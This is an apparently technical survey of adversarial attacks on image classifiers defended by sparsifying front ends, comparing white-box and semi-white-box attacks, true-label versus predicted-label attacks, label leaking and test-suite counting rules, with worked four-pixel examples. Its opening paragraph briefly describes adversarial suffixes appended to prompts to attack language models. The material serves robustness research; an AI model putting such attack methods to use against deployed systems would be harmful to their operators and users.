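Language models show a similar dependence on sparsity, although the theorem doesn't cover them. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a layer that represents a model's internal state by a small number of active features, then tests the model against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an attacker appends to a prompt. Suffixes computed on the model without the layer, as in a semi-white-box attack, worked better when the layer allowed more active features. The layer gave little protection when placed late in the model.

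Theorem 2 of Marzi and colleagues covers the white-box attack and needs more assumptions. The weights must be bounded, the ℓ₁ norm of each kept basis function must grow no faster than log N, and the function's largest entry must shrink towards zero as N grows (‖ψₖ‖∞ = o(1)). With probability approaching 1, the shift is then at most of order K polylog(N), where polylog(N) is some fixed power of log N. The reduction factor is thus O(K polylog(N)/N), compared with K/N for the semi-white-box attack.

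The proof starts from an upper bound on the white-box shift:

ε‖P_K(w, x)‖₁ ≤ ε Σ |ψₖ·w| ‖ψₖ‖₁.

The bound comes from adding the contributions of the kept functions without letting any of them cancel, and it is exact when the functions cover separate pixels. In the four-pixel example with K = 2, ψ₁ and ψ₃ overlap, so the bound is 10ε while the true shift is 7ε. Marzi and colleagues then argue that each ψₖ·w is a sum of many small independent terms, so it behaves like a normal variable with variance σ² and is very unlikely to be large. This step requires that no single entry of ψₖ dominate.

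The same conclusion follows from a shorter argument that uses no randomness. Since the weights are bounded, |ψₖ·w| is at most ‖w‖∞‖ψₖ‖₁, where ‖w‖∞ is the largest absolute weight. Substituting this into the upper bound gives a shift of at most εK‖w‖∞ times the square of the largest ℓ₁ norm among the kept functions. If those norms grow no faster than log N, the shift is at most of order K log²N for every such w. The only property of the basis functions this argument uses is their localisation, so the requirement on their largest entries is unnecessary.

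The theorem describes asymptotic growth and gives little numerical guarantee at the size of MNIST. For N = 784, log²N is about 44.4, and multiplying by 2% gives 0.89, which is almost no reduction even if the hidden constant is 1. If ρ stays at 2% while N grows, the bound eventually exceeds 1. For large inputs, the bound is informative only when K/N shrinks faster than log²N grows.

Average shifts for a specific case give a better idea of why localisation matters. Suppose that the weights are normally distributed, that K = 16 and N = 784, and that each kept function spreads evenly over m pixels which no other kept function uses. The white-box shift then averages √m times K/N of the undefended shift:

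| Pixels per basis function | Semi-white-box shift, share of undefended | White-box shift, share of undefended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 16 | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 49 | 2.0% | 14.3% |

In the last row, the 16 functions cover the whole image. Each function passes on only one number, but the white-box attacker can use every pixel the function covers to push that number in the harmful direction. The semi-white-box attacker takes the signs from w, and these signs mostly disagree with the function's shape, so a wider function gives this attacker no advantage. A semi-white-box test therefore can't distinguish a localised basis from a spread-out one, although the choice of basis changes the white-box shift by a factor of seven.

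The largest gap between the theorems and a real classifier is that trained weights are neither random nor independent of the images. The weight vector w of a linear support vector machine is a weighted sum of its training images. After retraining on sparsified images, w is a weighted sum of images built only from kept basis functions. A new image of the same digit will probably keep many of the same basis functions, so the projection should remove less of w than it would of a random vector. In the extreme case, the front end keeps every basis function in w, so P_K(w, x) = w and the front end weakens neither attack. This happens in the four-pixel example with w = (2, 2, 2, 2), for which all three shifts are 8ε.

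A front end that keeps the same features for every image needs no high-SNR condition. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) multiplies the image by a fixed matrix W and classifies the result. A linear classifier with weights u behind this matrix has effective weights Wᵀu for every image. If the margin exceeds ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, the attack cannot change the decision, so this comparison certifies robustness.

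They compared two ways of choosing W. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the images vary most, and each direction usually involves nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA restricts each direction to a few pixels, about 5% of them in the MNIST tests. A direction of length 1 on 39 pixels has an ℓ₁ norm of at most 6.3, while a dense one can reach 28. With a small neural network behind the matrix and an attacker who knew both, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. This fits the argument for localised functions, but the certificate doesn't cover the network they tested. Steunou and colleagues also acknowledge that sparsity alone doesn't guarantee a large margin.

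### Results on handwritten 3s and 7s

Marzi and colleagues tested the front end with a linear support vector machine on the 3s and 7s of MNIST, using three quarters of the images for training and the rest for testing. They applied the front end in a wavelet basis, retrained the classifier at several sparsity levels and found that ρ = 2% worked best. The accuracies at that level were:

| | Marzi and colleagues | Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, longer paper |
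|---|---|---|
| Range of pixel values | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Budget ε | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Budget as a share of the range | 12.5% | 10% |
| Wavelet | Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau 9/7 | Daubechies-5 |
| Clean images, no front end | 98.20% | 98.64% |
| Attacked images, no front end | 0% | 0.25% |
| Semi-white-box attack, front end | 97.31% | 98.37% |
| White-box attack, front end | 94.62% | 95.37% |

The front end of Marzi and colleagues improved accuracy on clean images from 98.20% to 98.59%. Discarding 98% of the coefficients therefore did no harm on this task, unlike in the four-pixel example, where there was no retraining.

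The two budgets are closer than they look. Pixels from −1 to 1 have twice the range of pixels from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.25 on the wider scale equals 0.125 on the narrower one. In their workshop paper, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give the same accuracies, 97.31% and 94.62%, with ε = 0.12 for pixels from 0 to 1, apparently for the same experiment on the other scale. On the same scale, the budget in the longer paper is about a fifth smaller than in the first. Accuracy there is roughly one percentage point higher under both attacks, but the wavelet also changed, so the smaller budget may not be the only reason.

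The difference between the attacks is clearer in error rates than in accuracies. With the front end, the classifier of Marzi and colleagues misclassified 1.41% of clean images, 2.69% after the semi-white-box attack and 5.38% after the white-box attack. The error rate was therefore twice as high when the attacker knew the defence. The undefended classifier misclassified every attacked image.

The 5.38% is still a lower bound on worst-case error. The white-box attack computes P_K(w, x) from the support of the clean image and perturbs the image once. According to the workshop paper, this perturbation is optimal only under the high-SNR condition. If an image's support can change, another perturbation within the budget might succeed where this one failed.

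The theory requires an orthonormal basis, but the wavelet in the first experiment, Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau 9/7, is biorthogonal, which means that one set of functions computes the coefficients and a slightly different set rebuilds the image. The front end's effect on e is therefore not a symmetric projection, so exchanging w and e in the formula isn't exact. The wavelet in the longer paper, Daubechies-5, is orthonormal, and the results there are similar.

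Some damage remains even when the support never changes, because the surviving coefficients carry their share of the perturbation to the classifier. *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by members of the same group, describes how a perturbation added to a strong coefficient can pass through the defence. In the four-pixel example, the white-box attack lowers the first coefficient from 1 to 0.92, and the front end passes 0.92 to the classifier.

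Their remedy is to round each coefficient to one of a few fixed levels. If the clean values form clusters more than 2ε‖ψₖ‖₁ apart, with the rounding thresholds halfway between them, no permitted perturbation can push a value across a threshold, so rounding removes the perturbation completely. Real coefficients don't separate so cleanly, so some of the perturbation still gets through. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) combined the two ideas by keeping only the signs of each image patch's largest coefficients. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the resulting network had 37.33% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack adapted to the defence, compared with 43.27% for an adversarially trained network of the same design.

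## True labels or the classifier's decisions: where the upper bound comes from

Marzi and colleagues used the true labels to attack the 3s and 7s. They call the error they report an upper bound because an attacker in practice usually lacks those labels. With the same weights, budget and knowledge of the front end, an attacker without the labels could cause at most that much error.

A semi-white-box attacker doesn't know the front end, which usually makes the measured error too low. Only the labels make it too high, and they do so in both the semi-white-box and white-box tests.

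### Why labels can only help

An attacker without labels has to choose a perturbation e from the input x alone. Suppose the choice works, so that the decision C(x + e) differs from the true label y. Then e lies within the budget, and an attacker with labels could have used it too. Every input on which the first attacker succeeds is therefore an input for which some permitted perturbation causes an error. An attacker with labels and an optimal search gets an error on all such inputs, by leaving alone those that the classifier already gets wrong and finding a working perturbation for the rest. Hence

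error without labels ≤ error with labels and an optimal search = worst-case error.

A semi-white-box attacker can't search the defended classifier, so this form of the argument doesn't apply. A weaker form still does. True labels are extra knowledge, so the best attack available with them does at least as much damage as the best one available without them.

Suppose we run an attack that needs a label as input twice, once with the true label y and once with the classifier's decision C(x). The two resulting error figures differ by at most the clean error, even if the attack is poor. On every input that the classifier gets right, the two labels are the same, so the two runs are also the same (given the same random numbers). The figures can therefore differ only on inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. An optimal search is needed only to know which figure is larger.

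If the attacker takes substitute labels from another source, such as a second network, the error rate of that source sets the limit instead.

### A thousand inputs

For a linear classifier with two classes, an input is within reach if the attack can shift its score across zero. Suppose that the classifier misclassifies 50 of 1,000 inputs and that 30 of these are within reach, along with 300 of the 950 inputs it gets right. The two attackers then cause these errors:

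| Inputs | Number | Errors, attacker with labels | Errors, attacker without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within reach | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Correct, out of reach | 650 | 0 | 0 |
| Misclassified, within reach | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Misclassified, out of reach | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 350 | 320 |

An attacker with the true labels pushes the 30 misclassified inputs further to the wrong side, where they stay errors. An attacker without the labels treats the classifier's decision as the true label and pushes against it, which moves these inputs into the correct class because there are only two. This accounts for the gap of 30 inputs, or 3 percentage points, between the two attacks. The gap cannot exceed the clean error of 5%, since only inputs that were already misclassified can be corrected this way.

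The attacker without labels can't avoid this loss by attacking more selectively. Attacking an input within reach creates an error if the classifier's decision was right and removes one if it was wrong, so it raises the expected number of errors whenever the decision is more likely right than wrong. If that is true at every score, this attacker can expect at most 320 errors.

In the experiment of Marzi and colleagues without a front end, the attack overturned every correct decision. If it could also change the decision on every misclassified image, an attacker without true labels would reverse all the classifier's decisions. The error would then equal the classifier's clean accuracy, 98.20%, instead of 100%.

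This argument assumes that the perturbation moves the score the way the attacker intends, which a front end can prevent. Take the four-pixel image again, with K = 1, weights (5, −1, −1, −1) and b = −0.98. The score after the front end is 0.02, so the decision is positive, but suppose the true label is negative. A semi-white-box attacker who uses the true label tries to raise the score, but the front end reverses the effect. At ε = 0.04 the score falls to −0.02 and the decision becomes correct. An attacker who uses the classifier's decision instead tries to lower the score, which raises it to 0.06, and the error remains. By Theorem 1, such reversals are rare for random weights and large K, but the bound on a semi-white-box figure depends on their rarity.

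### More than two classes

With many classes, an attacker without labels may move a misclassified input into another wrong class, where it still counts as an error. The gap between attacking with and without labels therefore shrinks to the misclassified inputs that the attack moves into the true class.

That can still be a large share, because the true class is often a close runner-up. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The true class had the highest score on 78.4% of clean images and was among the five highest on 94.0%. The network misclassified the other 21.6% of images, and on nearly three quarters of those the true class ranked second to fifth. An attacker who makes the smallest change that alters the decision will often correct such an image by accident.

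One remedy is to aim at a class that is almost certainly wrong. Kurakin and colleagues used the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which requires no labels. They compared an iterative attack towards this class with one that pushed away from the true label. On an ordinary network with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, accuracy was 0.7% under the first attack and 25.9% under the second. At a budget of 2, it was 23.3% and 31.4%.

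These results are consistent with the proof, because an attacker with labels could also have aimed at the least likely class. They show that an attack can use the true labels and still be far from optimal, even against an undefended classifier.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use the true labels more directly. For a network with L classes, their locally linear attack treats each of the L − 1 wrong classes as a separate two-class problem. It calculates how far the budget could raise each wrong class's score relative to the true class's, then uses the whole budget on the most promising one. On their undefended four-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.2, this attack reduced accuracy to 28.43%, compared with 42.01% under FGSM, which used the same labels. They do not claim that their attack is optimal. If it used the classifier's decisions instead of the true labels, the most promising class to target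 for a misclassified image might well be the true class.

### Is it fair to assume the labels?

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues justify the assumption that the labels are known by arguing that an accurate network can supply them. In their longer paper, they call this assumption "reasonable (mildly pessimistic)".

The paper's undefended MNIST network classifies 99.31% of clean images correctly, so using its decisions instead of the labels can change the measured error by at most 0.69 percentage points. For the ordinary ImageNet network above, the limit is 21.6 points. The assumption is therefore harmless on handwritten digits, but the same reasoning is much less reassuring on harder data. An attacker there might do better to label the images by hand, at least when attacking only a few.

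### When true labels make an attack weaker

Kurakin and colleagues also trained an Inception v3 network on FGSM examples and then tested it with FGSM. The table gives the accuracies, along with those of a network that they trained and tested with a one-step attack towards the least likely class:

| Training and test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with true labels | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
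| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Its error was 23.4% on clean images and 11.3% under the attack at ε = 8. The attack must therefore have corrected the network on at least 12.1% of all images, which is more than half of those it had misclassified when clean.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes each perturbation from the true label by a simple, predictable rule, so a network trained on many such perturbations can learn to recover the label from them. In their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't.

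The two rows of the table differ in training as well as in the test attack, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels. A separate comparison by Kurakin and colleagues comes closer. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained on true-label FGSM had 79.3% to 85.3% accuracy under that attack. A network trained with the predicted class instead had only 40.0% to 43.2% accuracy under the same attack, barely above the 36.7% to 40.7% of a network with no adversarial training. Most of the apparent robustness seems to have come from the labels.

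They found that the effect disappeared when the attack didn't use true labels, and also when it took many steps, presumably because the perturbations were then more varied. They therefore advised testers not to use FGSM with true labels, and to use the model's predicted class instead.

It is less clear how general the effect is. Kurakin and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST network from earlier work and found only 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) compared FGSM with versions aimed at the least likely class and at a random class, on networks trained with each of the three. FGSM was the strongest attack on every network. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that networks trained on one-step attacks were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, but that starting the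 training attacks from a random point within the budget prevented this.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports accuracy above the clean level even when the attack had no true labels. In the 1,000-input example, an attack without labels would raise accuracy if it corrected more inputs than it broke, which can happen when the attack is weak. The paper attributes the weakness to the gradient: after training on one-step examples, a step that should increase the loss can slightly reduce it. If so, part of the apparent leaking would come from the attack's poor search rather than from information about the label hidden in the image.

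A recent defence that uses no adversarial training shows the same failure. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) protects CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding (a list of numbers) with the embeddings of short text descriptions. ATAC flips and rotates the image to make five altered copies and measures how each alteration changes the embedding. If the changes all point in nearly the same direction, it treats the image as attacked and shifts the embedding along their average.

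Su and Balogh suspected that an attack on the true label gives itself away, because it pushes the embedding straight away from the correct class and the defence can reverse the push. They tested this by varying how much the attack relied on the label. The accuracies are averages over six image datasets:

| Attack, ε = 4/255 | CLIP alone | CLIP with ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD against the true label | 0.03% | 81.36% |
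| The same, stopped at the first error | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| PGD that moves the embedding as far as possible, without labels | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.21% | 35.44% |

The attack that used no labels was the weakest on CLIP alone, as the proof would suggest, but with ATAC it left accuracy far lower than PGD against the true label did. The attack towards a wrong class uses the true label only to avoid choosing it as the target. The defended model averages about 58% accuracy on clean images from these six datasets, so PGD against the true label raised its accuracy. Increasing the budget to 127.5/255 raised it further, to 88.74%.

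Su and Balogh computed these attacks without taking the defence into account, so the attacks are semi-white-box and their search could not be optimal. They also designed an attack that maximises the loss through CLIP and ATAC together. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to 5.83%, compared with 21.52% for the attack without labels and 86.27% for ordinary PGD. Once the search covered the whole system, the order of the attacks no longer contradicted the bound.

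### What the figure does not bound

A reported error is the worst-case error only if the search was optimal. Otherwise it is a lower bound on worst-case error, like the result of any other attack, even though it is called an "upper bound."

The error measured under an attack that uses true labels may not be an upper bound on the error an attacker without labels can cause. With the front end at ρ = 3.5% and ε = 0.2, the four-layer network of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had an error of 21.73% under the locally linear attack and 38.96% under PGD with 100 restarts, both using true labels. Replacing the labels with the classifier's decisions changes the attack only on the 1.03% of clean images that the defended network misclassifies, so PGD would still cause at least 37.93% error. This is well above the 21.73% measured with the locally linear attack.

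Knowing the defence can also matter more than having the labels. On the 3s and 7s, a white-box attacker who used the classifier's decisions instead of labels would cause an error of at least 3.97% (the measured 5.38% less the clean error of 1.41%), which is still above the semi-white-box figure of 2.69%. The bound applies to two attackers whose attacks are equally good and who differ only in whether they have the labels. It does not apply when one attacker knows the front end better or searches harder.

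### How test suites count labels and mistakes

Most current test suites give the attacker the true labels and use a fixed rule to count misclassified inputs. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, defines an adversarial example only for an input that the classifier gets right. Its attacks use the correct class in the loss, and the targeted ones aim at the nine highest-scoring other classes. AutoAttack counts inputs that the classifier already gets wrong as errors and doesn't attack them.

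*eval log*, a published record of one CIFAR-10 run, fits this rule. The classifier has 93.27% accuracy before the attacks, and the first attack runs on 37 batches of 256 images, enough for the 9,327 correctly classified images but not for all 10,000.

In the 1,000-input example, AutoAttack's rule gives 350 errors, the same number as for the attacker with labels. The rule also prevents accuracy under attack from exceeding clean accuracy, which can happen with label leaking. With this rule, the FGSM-trained ImageNet network could have scored at most 76.6% under attack, though that score would still have overstated its robustness because the attack was weak.

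In Foolbox, a software library for running attacks, the user supplies a label with each image, which can be the true label or the classifier's decision. An image counts as adversarial when the prediction differs from that label, so with true labels a misclassified image counts as adversarial before the attack begins. A tester who supplies the classifier's decisions simulates an attacker who doesn't have the true labels, and must compare the resulting predictions with the true labels afterwards to get the error.

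Some researchers attack every input and count how many decisions are correct afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) defines accuracy under attack this way. If the attack accidentally corrects a misclassified image, that image raises the accuracy under attack.

Others report an attack success rate, the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers it because accuracy under attack depends on clean accuracy as well as robustness, and models differ in clean accuracy. In the example, the rate is 300 out of 950, or 31.6%, for both attackers, because they behave identically on inputs the classifier gets right.

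However, the success rate has to be calculated from the individual inputs, not from the fall in accuracy. The attacker without labels reduces accuracy from 95% to 68%, which would give a success rate of only 28.4%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured this discrepancy across 36 real models and 19 attacks, and found that ignoring the corrected images understated the success rate by 3.09 percentage points on average.

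## Why the white-box attack can do less damage

On the 3s and 7s with ρ = 2%, the white-box attack caused twice as many errors as the semi-white-box attack. But when Marzi and colleagues let the front end keep more coefficients, the white-box attack, which is designed with knowledge of the front end, did less damage than the semi-white-box attack, which is designed without it. This seems impossible, because an attacker can always ignore what they know.

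### The argument that knowledge cannot hurt

Suppose that Alice knows only the classifier, while Bob knows both the classifier and the front end. Bob can do at least as much damage as Alice if four things are true:

1. Bob can ignore the front end and compute whatever Alice computes.
2. Both have the same budget ε, so Bob may use any perturbation that Alice may use.
3. Both have enough computing power for the same attacks, so Bob can afford to run Alice's.
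4. Bob searches optimally, which means that he uses the perturbation that does most damage to the defended classifier.

The first three premises imply that Bob can choose Alice's perturbation, and the fourth implies that he uses it or a better one. This holds for each image, so it also holds for the error over a whole test set. The largest error an attacker can cause therefore never falls as the attacker learns more, and it cannot exceed the worst-case error.

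Głuch and Urbanke (2020) build these premises into their definitions in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and may query the classifier at most q times. An attacker allowed 1,000 queries may stop after ten, so the achievable error cannot fall as q grows. They treat black-box and white-box attacks as the two ends of one range, and they measure security by the number of queries needed to reach a fixed share, such as half, of the error that an attacker with full knowledge could cause. They prove that, on a simple two-dimensional task, this number grows at least in proportion to training set size for a classifier that copies the class of the nearest training example.

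The argument is about what attackers can do, but an experiment only tests the particular attacks that were run. If a better-informed attack does less damage, at least one of the argument's premises must be false for that pair of attacks. The budgets might differ, for instance because one test used pixels from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 1. Or the better-informed attack might need more computation per step and so run for fewer steps.

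Neither explanation fits the 2018 experiments on linear classifiers. Both attacks had the same budget and the true labels, and each was a single formula that needs almost no computing. Instead, the fourth premise fails. The white-box formula is optimal only under the high-SNR condition, and it has no step that checks this condition or compares the result with the semi-white-box perturbation.

### Accuracy as ρ and ε grow

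Marzi and colleagues plotted accuracy against ρ with ε fixed at 0.25, for pixels from −1 to 1. In the longer paper, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues repeated this at ε = 0.1 for pixels from 0 to 1, with ρ running from 1% to 20%. They also fixed ρ at 2% and varied ε from 0 to 1. In all three plots, accuracy is lower under the white-box attack at small ρ and ε, and lower under the semi-white-box attack at larger values. Both papers explain that the perturbation has changed the support, so the white-box attack is aimed at the "wrong subspace". It is designed for the coefficients that the front end keeps for x, but the front end receives x + e and keeps different ones.

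Raising either ρ or ε makes such changes more likely. If an attack changes every pixel by exactly ε, the perturbation's coefficients have a root-mean-square size of ε, because an orthonormal basis preserves the sum of squares. At ε = 0.1, an image coefficient of about 0.1 is therefore no larger than a typical coefficient of the perturbation. A larger ρ makes the front end go further down the sorted list, where the image coefficients are this small. A larger ε makes the perturbation's coefficients comparable in size to larger image coefficients.

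This explains why the white-box attack is weaker than its formula predicts, but not why the semi-white-box attack can do more damage. One reason is that the two attacks change different pixels. With localised wavelets and a small ρ, the kept functions may cover only part of the image. P_K(w, x) is zero elsewhere, so the white-box formula leaves those pixels unchanged. If the front end keeps a function from that unchanged region after the attack, the white-box perturbation does no damage through it, whereas the semi-white-box attack has already pushed every pixel there against its weight.

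Because the front end keeps the largest coefficients, it also tends to pass on the most harmful parts of the semi-white-box perturbation. Some coefficients are close to zero in the clean image and enter the support only because of the attack. In the random-weight model of Theorem 1, for functions that cover many pixels, the average contribution of such a coefficient to the score shift grows with the square of its size in the perturbation, so one twice the typical size contributes about four times as much.

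The two attacks must coincide again at ρ = 100%, where the front end keeps every coefficient and returns its input unchanged. The support then cannot change, so P_K(w, x) = w and both formulas give ε sgn(w). Retraining on the unchanged images gives back the undefended classifier, so accuracy under both attacks ends at that classifier's 0.25% at ε = 0.1. The order of the two accuracies changes somewhere between ρ = 2% and ρ = 100%. Close to 100%, the front end discards only a few small coefficients, so P_K(w, x) has nearly the same signs as w and the two attacks are almost the same.

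The plot of accuracy against ε includes budgets at which no defence could work. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier must give that image a single label. Worst-case accuracy on the 3s and 7s is then at most about one half, whatever the front end does. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so worst-case accuracy is zero. If accuracy under an attack stays well above these limits, the attack has failed to find the worst case.

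### The four-pixel image at ε = 0.2

The four-pixel example shows the reversal. The image is x = ψ₁ + 0.9ψ₃, the weights are (3, −1, 2, 2), and the front end keeps one coefficient, so the clean score is 3. The true class is positive, so the attackers try to lower the score.

- **White-box formula.** The attack darkens all four pixels by 0.2, which lowers the coefficient on ψ₁ from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the one on ψ₃ at 0.9. The front end now keeps ψ₃ instead. Since w·ψ₃ = 2.83, the score is 0.9 × 2.83 = 2.55, a fall of 0.45.
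- **Semi-white-box attack.** The attack brightens the second pixel by 0.2 and darkens the others by 0.2. The coefficient on ψ₁ falls to 0.8 and the one on ψ₃ to 0.62, so the support stays the same. The score is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, a fall of 0.60.
- **Best perturbation.** The attacker changes the pixels by (−0.2, 0.048, −0.2, −0.2). Both coefficients fall to about 0.72, with ψ₃ very slightly ahead. The front end keeps ψ₃, and the score drops to 2.05, a fall of 0.95.

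The attacker can find the best perturbation by treating each possible support separately. For a fixed support, the score is linear in e, and the requirement that the front end choose that support is a set of linear inequalities. In the example, the attacker gains by lowering both coefficients together, because the front end keeps whichever is larger. Leaving ψ₃'s coefficient slightly larger is best because the classifier gives ψ₃ a weight of 2.83, compared with 3 for ψ₁.

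The table shows how far the score falls at several budgets:

| ε | White-box shift predicted by the formula | White-box attack, actual | Semi-white-box attack | Best perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.28 |

The white-box perturbation changes the support as soon as ε exceeds 0.05, and the fall jumps from 0.30 to 0.45. A larger budget does no further damage because the attack doesn't affect the coefficient on ψ₃. The fall under the semi-white-box attack is 3ε, which reaches 0.45 at ε = 0.15. Above that budget, the semi-white-box attack does more damage.

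The predicted shift also no longer bounds the damage. At ε = 0.10 the best perturbation does slightly more damage than the formula predicts, and at ε = 0.20 it does less.

The margin determines whether the reversal appears in the error rate. With b = −2.5, the clean score would be 0.5, and the semi-white-box attack would change the decision but the white-box attack would not. With b = −2.2, the clean score would be 0.8, and neither attack would succeed, although the best perturbation would change the decision.

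### Why Proposition 1 gives no warning

In the example, the smallest kept coefficient λ is 1 and the largest ℓ₁ norm M is 2, so the inequality in Proposition 1, λ/ε > 2M, holds for every budget ε below 0.25. But an attacker can change the support once ε reaches about 0.041. A tester who checked only the inequality would find nothing wrong at ε = 0.2, even though the attack given by the white-box formula already does less damage there than the semi-white-box attack.

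The proposition covers only exactly sparse images. Here the front end discards a coefficient of 0.9, so the attacker has to close a gap of only 0.1.

For images that are only approximately sparse, Marzi and colleagues remark that a smaller K lets the condition hold for larger perturbations but distorts the image more. The inequality does hold for larger perturbations, because λ cannot fall when the front end keeps fewer coefficients, but the support does not necessarily survive them. With K = 2, the four-pixel image is exactly sparse, so the front end discards only zeros. Reducing K to 1 raises λ from 0.9 to 1 but shrinks the gap from 0.9 to 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the support is therefore safe with K = 2 but not with K = 1.

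For K = 2, both attacks lower the score by 7ε = 1.4, and no perturbation can lower it more. For K = 1, the white-box attack does less damage than the semi-white-box attack because the gap between the kept and discarded coefficients is small.

*Signal Models for Robust Deep Learning* (Gopalakrishnan, 2020), a doctoral thesis, briefly discusses the low-SNR case and gives both causes, a large ε and an image that is only approximately sparse. It then sets the case aside because low SNR "occurs only for large values of ε or ρ". The four-pixel image shows that this isn't always true, but it doesn't show how often real digits behave this way.

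In the longer paper, most real digits kept most of their support under attack. For the linear classifier, however, that measurement used the white-box formula, which treats the support as fixed and isn't designed to change it. The overlap under this attack therefore doesn't measure how much of the support an attacker could change on purpose.

If the front end always keeps the same features, as the fixed matrix of Steunou and colleagues does, the formula for the best perturbation against a linear classifier is exact at every budget, so a less informed attack can never do better. In the four-pixel example, a front end that always kept ψ₁ would allow a fall of 6ε, or 1.2 at ε = 0.2. The best attack achieves only 0.95 when the support can change, so here the changing support gives the classifier a little real protection as well as weakening the white-box formula.

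### Recomputing the support

The obvious repair is to compute the support at the perturbed image instead of the clean one, and to repeat this as the perturbation changes. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use

e⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = ε sgn(P_K(w, x + e⁽ⁱ⁾)),

and suggest starting from the semi-white-box perturbation. They report that this iterated projection does more damage than the plain white-box attack where the high-SNR condition fails. Marzi and colleagues had also noted that better iterative attacks were easy to devise, but did not pursue them.

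In the four-pixel example the procedure never settles. The signs below are negative because the attacker wants to lower the score, and ε = 0.2:

| Step | Perturbation | Support of x + e | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (semi-white-box) | −ε(1, −1, 1, 1) | {1} | 0.60 |
| 1 | −ε(1, 1, 1, 1) | {3} | 0.45 |
| 2 | −ε(1, −1, 0, 0) | {1} | 0 |
| 3 | −ε(1, 1, 1, 1) | {3} | 0.45 |

Each step attacks the coefficient that the front end kept at the previous step, which makes the front end switch to the other coefficient. From step 1 on, the perturbation alternates between two values. If the tester stops after an even number of steps, the attack does no damage. A tester who keeps the most damaging perturbation gets 0.60, the same as at the starting point. Keeping the best iterate thus guarantees that the attack is never weaker than the semi-white-box one, but in this case the attack is no stronger.

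The thesis changes the update to

e⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = e⁽ⁱ⁾ + δ sgn(P_K(w, x + e⁽ⁱ⁾)), with δ < ε,

so that the support doesn't vary too much from one step to the next. This works much better in the example. Suppose the attacker starts from the clean image, uses δ = 0.01 and clips each pixel's change to 0.2. The attack first lowers the coefficient on ψ₁ until it meets the one on ψ₃, and then lowers both by turns. After about 45 steps it alternates between two perturbations, and the better one lowers the score by 0.93, close to the maximum of 0.95.

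The four-pixel case is easy because only two supports are within reach. With 784 coefficients and K = 15, there are about 10³¹ possible supports. Many are out of reach for any given image, but too many remain for a tester to solve a separate linear problem for each. A method that moves from one support to the next may stop at a perturbation that is only locally optimal.

### The same reversal in a neural network

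Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also tested several ways of including the front end in an attack on their four-layer MNIST network, with ρ = 3.5% and ε = 0.2. One version ignores the front end when it computes the gradient, as if the front end passed every change through. Another projects the gradient onto the coefficients that the front end keeps for the input. The last recomputes this projection 20 times within each attack step. The table gives the accuracy of the defended network, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

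| Attack | Front end ignored in the gradient | Projection | Iterated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally linear, one step | 82.02% | 86.08% | 78.27% |
| FGSM | 85.35% | 88.18% | 85.84% |
| Locally linear, iterative | 76.00% | 77.27% | 74.38% |
| FGSM, iterative | 74.97% | 79.88% | 75.33% |
| FGSM, iterative with momentum | 74.79% | 73.55% | Not reported |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 64.62% | 65.48% | 61.04% |

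In five of the six rows, the plain projection did less damage than ignoring the front end, even though it uses more information about the defence. The iterated projection was the strongest version for both locally linear attacks and for PGD, but it was slightly weaker than ignoring the front end for FGSM and iterative FGSM.

The comparison also tests the premise about computing power. Each PGD run took 100 steps, so 100 restarts with 20 projections per step required 200,000 projections per image, 20 times as many as plain projection. The 3.58 points that PGD gained over the version that ignored the front end may therefore come partly from the extra computation. The iterative locally linear attack with iterated projections used 100 larger steps, while the other two versions used 1,000 smaller ones.

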